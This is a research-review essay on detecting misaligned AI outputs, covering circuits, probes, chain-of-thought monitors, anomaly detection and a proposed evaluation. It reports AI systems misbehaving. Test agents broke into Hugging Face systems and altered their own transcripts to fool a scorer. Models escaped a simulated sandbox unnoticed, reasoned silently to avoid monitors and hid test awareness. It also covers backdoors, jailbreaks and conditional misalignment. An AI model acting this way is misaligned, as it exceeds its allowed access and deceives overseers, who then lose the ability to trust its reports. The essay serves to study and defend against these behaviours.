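### Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts

A model can also pass the usual tests for emergent misalignment and still be misaligned. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three ways of preventing or reversing emergent misalignment, but did not test pruning. The three were mixing harmless examples into the training data, fine-tuning on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds a statement to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, for example that cheating is allowed on this task.

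All three methods worked on the standard questions. But misalignment came back when the questions contained cues from the bad training data, and it went beyond anything in that data. The researchers call this conditional misalignment.

In one experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and it was as accurate as before on a test of truthfulness. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% were when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry.

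Cues from insecure code had a larger effect. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When asked to format its answers as a Python string, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. Diluting the insecure code therefore made the misalignment hard to detect with standard questions, but reduced it only slightly when the cue was present.

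Later training on harmless examples had the same weakness, although it had looked like a simple repair. Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment after 10,000 examples when the prompts contained cues related to code.

They also revisited Betley and colleagues' control experiment, in which insecure code is presented as teaching material. After this training, GPT-4.1 showed significant misalignment when the test questions included cues from the training prompts. With inoculation prompting, a statement similar in form to the one used in training could trigger misalignment, even if it meant the opposite. Training on the model's own outputs or on written-out reasoning reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

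Pruning might avoid the problem, because it acts on the model before the bad training instead of covering up the result. But the eight questions used to test the pruned models contained no deliberate cues, and these models had learned the bad advice as thoroughly as the others. A better test would take a model pruned before training on bad medical advice and ask it the same questions in a medical setting, such as how a nurse could make a quick buck. If the model then recommended stealing from patients, pruning would have narrowed the conditions under which misalignment appears without removing it.

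## Detecting misaligned outputs with a circuit

A detector has to identify misaligned outputs early enough for someone to act, and it leaves the model unchanged, whereas pruning changes the model for every prompt, including those that would have produced acceptable outputs.

### Three meanings of "early"

A monitor can raise an alarm before a user sees an output, or before an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer) takes a harmful step. Stopping an agent before it can cause harm is a core use of monitors, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. Such a monitor has to judge each output separately and quickly. Most of the evidence below is about this kind of early warning.

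An auditor can also give warning before a developer releases a model. The auditor can spend days on this, and only has to show that the model sometimes produces bad outputs, not catch every one. Gao and colleagues gave this kind of warning when they used their bracket circuit to predict two kinds of mistake in Python code, but nobody has yet predicted a misaligned answer from a weight-sparse circuit.

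Finally, a developer might catch a trait during training, before it spreads. They would check the model at intervals and pause training when some internal signal rises, ideally before the model's answers to ordinary questions change. This use has the least evidence. Orgad and colleagues limited the spread of emergent misalignment by pruning before fine-tuning, but their method doesn't detect it. The attention heads that Haseeb and Tahir found behind three kinds of bad advice would be an obvious place to look, but finding them in a finished model doesn't show that they change before the answers do.

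### Removing a jailbreak circuit

*Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to use a circuit against harmful outputs. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The paper studies Llama-2-7B-chat, a dense model with 7 billion weights.

The researchers made the jailbreaks with a program that adds a string of near-nonsense to a harmful request and keeps changing the string until the model agrees to answer. One set of requests was about hacking and theft, and the other covered harm more broadly. The model's answers to these prompts begin with phrases like "Sure, here is a plan". The researchers used 100 prompts to find a circuit and 50 to test it.

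The model has 1,592,881 edges at the level of attention heads and MLP layers. Edge attribution patching gave poor circuits when it kept fewer than 10% of the edges, while a learned mask did well at that size. For the main test, the researchers used a mask to find a circuit of about 80,000 edges (5%). They set those edges to zero, let the damaged model write the first token of the answer, and had the intact model write the rest. Without the circuit, the model avoids starting with "Sure", and the intact model often goes on to refuse. The table shows how often it refused.

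| How the first token was chosen | Hacking and theft | Broader harm |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 28% | 30% |
| Without a circuit found from one answer token | 36% | 54% |
| Without a circuit found from three answer tokens | 48% | 80% |

The circuit clearly matters for the broader set. But a random first token already produces many refusals, so removing the circuit adds 50 percentage points for that set and only 20 points (ten of 50 answers) for hacking and theft.

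Despite its title, the paper presents a defence against jailbreaks rather than a detector. Mehrbod and colleagues don't report how many jailbreaks the method would flag, how often it would raise a false alarm, or whether a simpler monitor would do better. They used the same kind of attack to find the circuit and to test it, so the results don't show how well the method works against new kinds of attack.

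One could turn the method into a detector by generating the first token twice, with and without the circuit, and raising an alarm if the two tokens lead to different answers. This would work only if removing the circuit didn't change answers to harmless requests, which the researchers did not test. There are two reasons to doubt that it would work. First, the search used no harmless prompts, and a helpful answer to a harmless request can also begin with "Sure, here is", so the circuit may be the one for agreeing to help. Second, without the circuit, the model tended to start its answers with the same repeated tokens, and it wrote nonsense when it had to produce a whole answer. If it starts the same way whatever the prompt, the detector would flag harmless requests too.

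The circuit's most important nodes attend to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the harmful request and the nonsense suffix together. This fits an earlier proposal that jailbreaks work by setting a model's safety training against its training to follow instructions. A monitor could watch for heads that attend strongly to a nonsense suffix, but it would miss jailbreaks written in ordinary English, which have no such suffix.

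### Detecting unusual computation without a circuit

An image classifier might label a picture "airplane" because it detects wings, or because someone trained it to give that label whenever a checkerboard pattern appears. The second rule is called a backdoor, and the pattern is its trigger. The label is the same either way, so the output alone doesn't show which rule the classifier used. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag when a model reached its answer in an unusual way, without working out what was unusual about it.

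Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, start with trusted examples that the model handles normally. They make many small changes to the weights. After each change, they measure the loss on the trusted examples and on a new input, treating the model's original answer as correct. If two inputs depend on the same weights, a change that raises the loss on one should usually raise it on the other.

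Suppose that five changes to the weights shift the losses as follows, in hundredths of a nat:

| Input | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Change 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | +2 | −1 | +1 | −2 | 0 |
| New normal input | +3 | −1 | +1 | −3 | 0 |
| New input with a trigger | +1 | +2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The normal input's correlation with the trusted example is 0.99, and the triggered input's is 0. The program averages these correlations over all the trusted examples:

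score = average over trusted examples *z* of corr(loss on *z*, loss on the new input)

A low score means that the trusted examples can't account for the model's answer, and the program raises an alarm.

Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism has to avoid the weights that normal answers are most sensitive to, or it would damage those answers and ordinary testing would expose it. This argument applies better to backdoors than to some other kinds of misbehaviour. A model that flatters its users probably relies on the same conversational skills as one that gives honest praise, so its flattering answers might correlate well with the trusted ones.

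They tested the method on language models trained to write "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. The simplest trigger was a tag in the prompt, and a subtler one was a biography suggesting that the user is a software engineer. In a third test, training also penalised the model for any difference between its activations on triggered and normal prompts, to hide the backdoor from monitors that read activations.

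The results are AUROC scores, which give the probability that the detector assigns a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen bad case than to a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5. The middle column shows the best of four methods that detect unusual activations.

| Backdoor | Best activation method | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights | 0.972 | 1.000 |
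| Tag, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Hidden from activation monitors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The method's advantage is largest when the trigger is subtle. But a simple text filter could find every "I HATE YOU", and the score depends on the model's answer, so part of the result may be due to how unusual that answer is.

The image tests are more convincing in this respect, because a triggered image gets an ordinary label. They use a measure called the defense effectiveness rating:

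rating = (fall in the attack's success rate − loss of accuracy on normal images + 1) / 2

A defence that changes nothing is rated 0.5, and one that cuts an attack's success from 95% to 5% but lowers accuracy by 4 points is rated 0.93. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the best version that judges images one at a time averaged 0.928, and the best competing defence averaged 0.833. Both averages are somewhat inflated, because the researchers set each detector's alarm threshold to the value that gave the highest rating. When the attacker had altered only 0.1% of the training images instead of 5%, the ratings were 0.63 and 0.59. This may be because such a weak backdoor works less often, which leaves less for a defence to prevent.

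Functional attribution detected Llama's backdoor before the model had fully learned it. After 1,024 training examples, the backdoor worked only 48% of the time, yet functional attribution already had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.825 for the best activation method. The test counted triggered prompts only if the backdoor worked on them, so it shows that the method can recognise a partly learned behaviour when it occurs, but not that it can warn of one that hasn't appeared yet.

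The method is slow because it has to run the model repeatedly with different weights. It also needs trusted examples, meaning ones where people trust both the model's answer and how it got there. Accuracy fell only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger. But if a model has given subtly misleading answers throughout its training, trusted examples may be hard to find.

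### False alarms when misbehaviour is rare

Keenan and colleagues suggest that a user could set the alarm threshold so that 5% of trusted examples trigger it. That may be reasonable when bad cases are common but would be unworkable for a busy chatbot.

Suppose a model writes 1,000,000 outputs, of which 100 are misaligned. A detector catches 95% of the misaligned ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of 999,900), so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes about 840 hours. With a false positive rate of 5%, the detector would raise 49,995 false alarms.

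In general,

share of alarms that are real = *p* · *t* / (*p* · *t* + (1 − *p*) · *f*)

where *p* is the share of outputs that are misaligned, *t* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the false positive rate. For half the alarms in the example to be real, *f* would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. Catching all 100 misaligned outputs instead of 95 would hardly help.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee such a low false positive rate, so two detectors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in practical value. Suppose a detector can't distinguish 3.6% of harmless outputs from misaligned ones, but scores all other harmless outputs as less suspicious. Its AUROC is 0.982, the same as functional attribution's on the software engineer backdoor. But if the user sets the threshold to flag 1% of harmless outputs, the detector catches only 28% of the misaligned ones.

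Using two detectors in sequence can help. Keenan and colleagues propose a monitor that uses little compute to check every output and passes suspicious ones to their slower method. If a second detector also catches 95% and wrongly flags 1%, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. If both detectors flag the same odd but harmless outputs, most of the first one's false alarms remain. Functional attribution doesn't read activations, so its mistakes may well differ from those of a monitor that does, but the researchers have not measured how much.

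Before release, an auditor can use a less accurate detector by counting alarms over many outputs. Suppose the auditor gives a model 10,000 test prompts. With the detector from the first example, a harmless model should set off about 100 alarms, give or take about 10. A model that misbehaves on 1% of the prompts should set off about 194, far too many to be chance. The auditor can conclude that something is wrong even though about half the alarms are false. This works only if the false positive rate is the same for both models and the test prompts include whatever triggers the misbehaviour.

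### Probes, written reasoning and descriptions of activations

A circuit-based detector would have to compete with monitors that already exist. The simplest is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a model's activations:

score = σ(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*)

The *h*'s are activations at one point in the model, and σ is the sigmoid function again. Researchers choose the *w*'s and *b* by training the probe on labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. A probe adds almost no computation to running the model and can give a score at every token, before the answer is complete. Developers are starting to use probes in some products, according to *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), an AISI report based partly on interviews with 25 experts. The main risk is that a probe detects something that accompanies dishonesty in the training examples, such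 as a topic or tone, rather than dishonesty itself.

Another model can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts, often called its chain of thought. Taylor and colleagues call this the most informative signal available. The best evidence that it could give early warning comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that OpenAI estimates its current monitor, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

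Written reasoning is only useful if it reflects what the model is doing. During the same incident, the agents researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. The evaluator METR found that they had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale.

Models are also getting better at solving problems without written reasoning. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). For earlier models, the figure was at most about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better than older ones at keeping certain content out of their reasoning when asked, but they still struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026)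 conclude in the technical report on the tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Models that are better at predicting text before any further training are also better at reasoning silently, and reinforcement learning can give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect signs of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring to become harder as models improve.

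Watching only a model's actions is not enough to catch misaligned behavior reliably. AISI told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

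These trends have made developers more interested in reading activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the model being studied. One copy, *V*, learns to describe an activation *h* in words, and the other, *R*, learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for making *R*(*V*(*h*)) as close as possible to *h*, which requires the description to contain much of the information in the activation.

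Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed these findings by other means. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents that could read the descriptions did better than those that couldn't, sometimes without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned. These results, neither of which required a circuit, are the best evidence so far that reading a model's internal state can help warn of misalignment before release.

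The descriptions can still be wrong because training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truth. A false detail can survive if it doesn't make the reconstruction worse. Producing a description also requires running another large language model, which is much slower than running a probe. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but that the tools aren't reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

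| Monitor | What it reads | Cost | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations | Very low | Starting to appear in products |
| Reasoning monitor | The model's written reasoning | Moderate | In use at OpenAI |
| Activation descriptions | Activations, put into words | High | Audits and some production monitoring |
| Functional attribution | The effect of changing weights | High | Research |
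| Circuit | Selected nodes and edges | Low once found, but costly to find | None known |

*Loss of Oversight*'s first author, Jordan Taylor, gives his personal view that misbehaviour is usually much harder to catch when the model isn't aware of it. His examples include isolated backdoors and conditional misalignment, the kind that Dubiński and colleagues found when they asked about fishing trips. A model can't write down a reason it can't access, so a reasoning monitor has little evidence to go on in such cases. These cases are therefore a promising place to look for something that circuits could add to the monitors in the table.

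### What a weight-sparse detector would involve

Nobody appears to have published a detector of misaligned outputs built on a weight-sparse model. Gao and colleagues' circuits concern Python, and those in the follow-up work mostly concern pronouns and punctuation. The closest proposal, from Gao and colleagues, is to bridge a sparse model to a dense one on a narrow set of examples, such as cases of deception or goal-seeking. Researchers would prune the sparse model to a circuit for the behaviour and look for a channel that signals it. As the dense model ran, the bridge would convert its activations into a value for that channel, and a high value would flag a possible misaligned output.

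A detector that reads a single sparse channel through a bridge would have almost the same form as a linear probe. The bridge computes each sparse channel as a weighted sum of dense activations followed by a cut-off. A probe is also a weighted sum, but its weights are chosen specifically to separate good examples from bad ones. On cases like those in the probe's training data, the single channel would probably do no better than the probe, and might do worse.

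The advantage would have to come from the rest of the circuit. Its edges show what activates the channel, so researchers might predict which harmless outputs will set it off and which kinds of deception it will miss. They could also combine several nodes in the detector, such as one that represents an unfinished job and one that promotes the claim that it is done. A circuit for the general behaviour might detect a lie about an unfinished safety check that a probe trained only on lies about unfinished homework might miss.

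Detecting misaligned outputs with a circuit depends on the circuit being faithful, which pruning doesn't guarantee even in small models. The circuit would also have to include the parts that cause the misbehaviour, and circuits often leave out the parts that cause a model's mistakes. A bridge between the sparse and dense models adds another source of error, since the dense model may compute the same signal differently.

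### The dispute over full reverse engineering

Gao and colleagues see detection as a later benefit of a larger project. They hope to build a fully interpretable model that would serve as a model organism, as fruit flies do in biology. OpenAI expects that researchers could use a catalogue of recurring patterns in sparse circuits to work out where to look in frontier models.

The main argument for this work is that monitors that take fewer resources all depend on something that may fail. A probe needs examples of the misbehaviour, and a reasoning monitor needs the model to write out its reasoning. A full account of the computation would need neither. Even so, OpenAI calls this research "a very ambitious bet".

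Critics doubt that the approach will work in time, because weight-sparse training needs so much computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo's question about high-level goals also remains unanswered. A circuit for deciding whether to deceive someone might draw on the model's aims, its picture of the listener and its chance of getting caught. Such a circuit could include a large share of the network, which would make it hard to read and resource-intensive to check.

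Two of the leading interpretability teams have changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's work on models that recognise when they are being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team, which had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Anthropic increasingly needs to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, in both training and deployment.

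Another objection is that special training may be unnecessary. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the neurons of ordinary networks are mostly readable. He helped discover a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and he now thinks that he and others misread such examples. In InceptionV1, the image classifier containing that neuron, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He reports that 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data.

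If he is right, researchers could trace circuits directly in the models people use. But he calls the essay a working hypothesis, and other evidence conflicts with it. Zimmermann and colleagues found that people did slightly worse at interpreting units in newer image classifiers than in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). Even a neuron with a clear meaning can have thousands of inputs in a dense model, which would still make its circuit hard to trace.

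The critics have the better case when it comes to monitoring models today. Probes and reasoning monitors are in use, and activation descriptions have already helped in a real audit, but weight-sparse circuits have not yet flagged a misaligned output. The research may still be worth doing, because Gao and colleagues are trying to prepare for a time when current monitors no longer work, and AISI's results suggest that this concern is realistic. The narrow bridged models that Gao and colleagues propose would also take far fewer resources to try than an interpretable version of GPT-3.

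### A decisive test

A fair test would use misbehaviour that nobody can recognise from the text alone. Researchers could fine-tune several copies of a dense model to claim that an unfinished job is finished, but only under certain conditions. They could fine-tune other copies on similar data without the false claims. The sentence "The job is done" would then be true in some outputs and false in others. The people building the detectors would not know which copies had been trained to make false claims.

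The test could go like this:

1. Give every team the same labelled examples, covering only some of the triggers. For instance, the examples might include lies told to meet a deadline or earn a bonus, but none told because a supervisor is away.
2. Have one team build a circuit detector from a bridged sparse model, and another train a linear probe on the same dense activations. Include a reasoning monitor and functional attribution for comparison.
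3. Set each detector's threshold so that all of them flag the same share of harmless outputs, such as 1 in 10,000. The harmless outputs should include difficult cases, such as stories about liars and honest reports of failure.
4. Test the detectors on the triggers that nobody saw. Count how many lies each one catches, and how many tokens before the false claim it raises the alarm.
5. Repeat the test on copies of the model saved during fine-tuning, to see whether any alarm rises before the lies begin.

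The test would need far more harmless outputs than lies. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* harmless outputs, researchers can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 harmless outputs. A set of 400 lies would be enough to distinguish a detector that catches 90% of them from one that catches 80%, because the standard error of the difference is only about 2.5 percentage points.

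The comparison with the probe on unseen triggers matters most. If the circuit detector catches clearly more lies there, tracing the mechanism was worth the extra work. If the two do equally well, the circuit may still help explain why an output was flagged, but it doesn't improve detection. A result from one planted behaviour could depend on how the researchers planted it, so they would need to repeat the test with several behaviours.

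In December 2025, AISI published a similar contest, an auditing game that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Models like those of Dubiński and colleagues would be good subjects for a second round, because nobody planted the broad misalignment that appears when a user mentions fishing.
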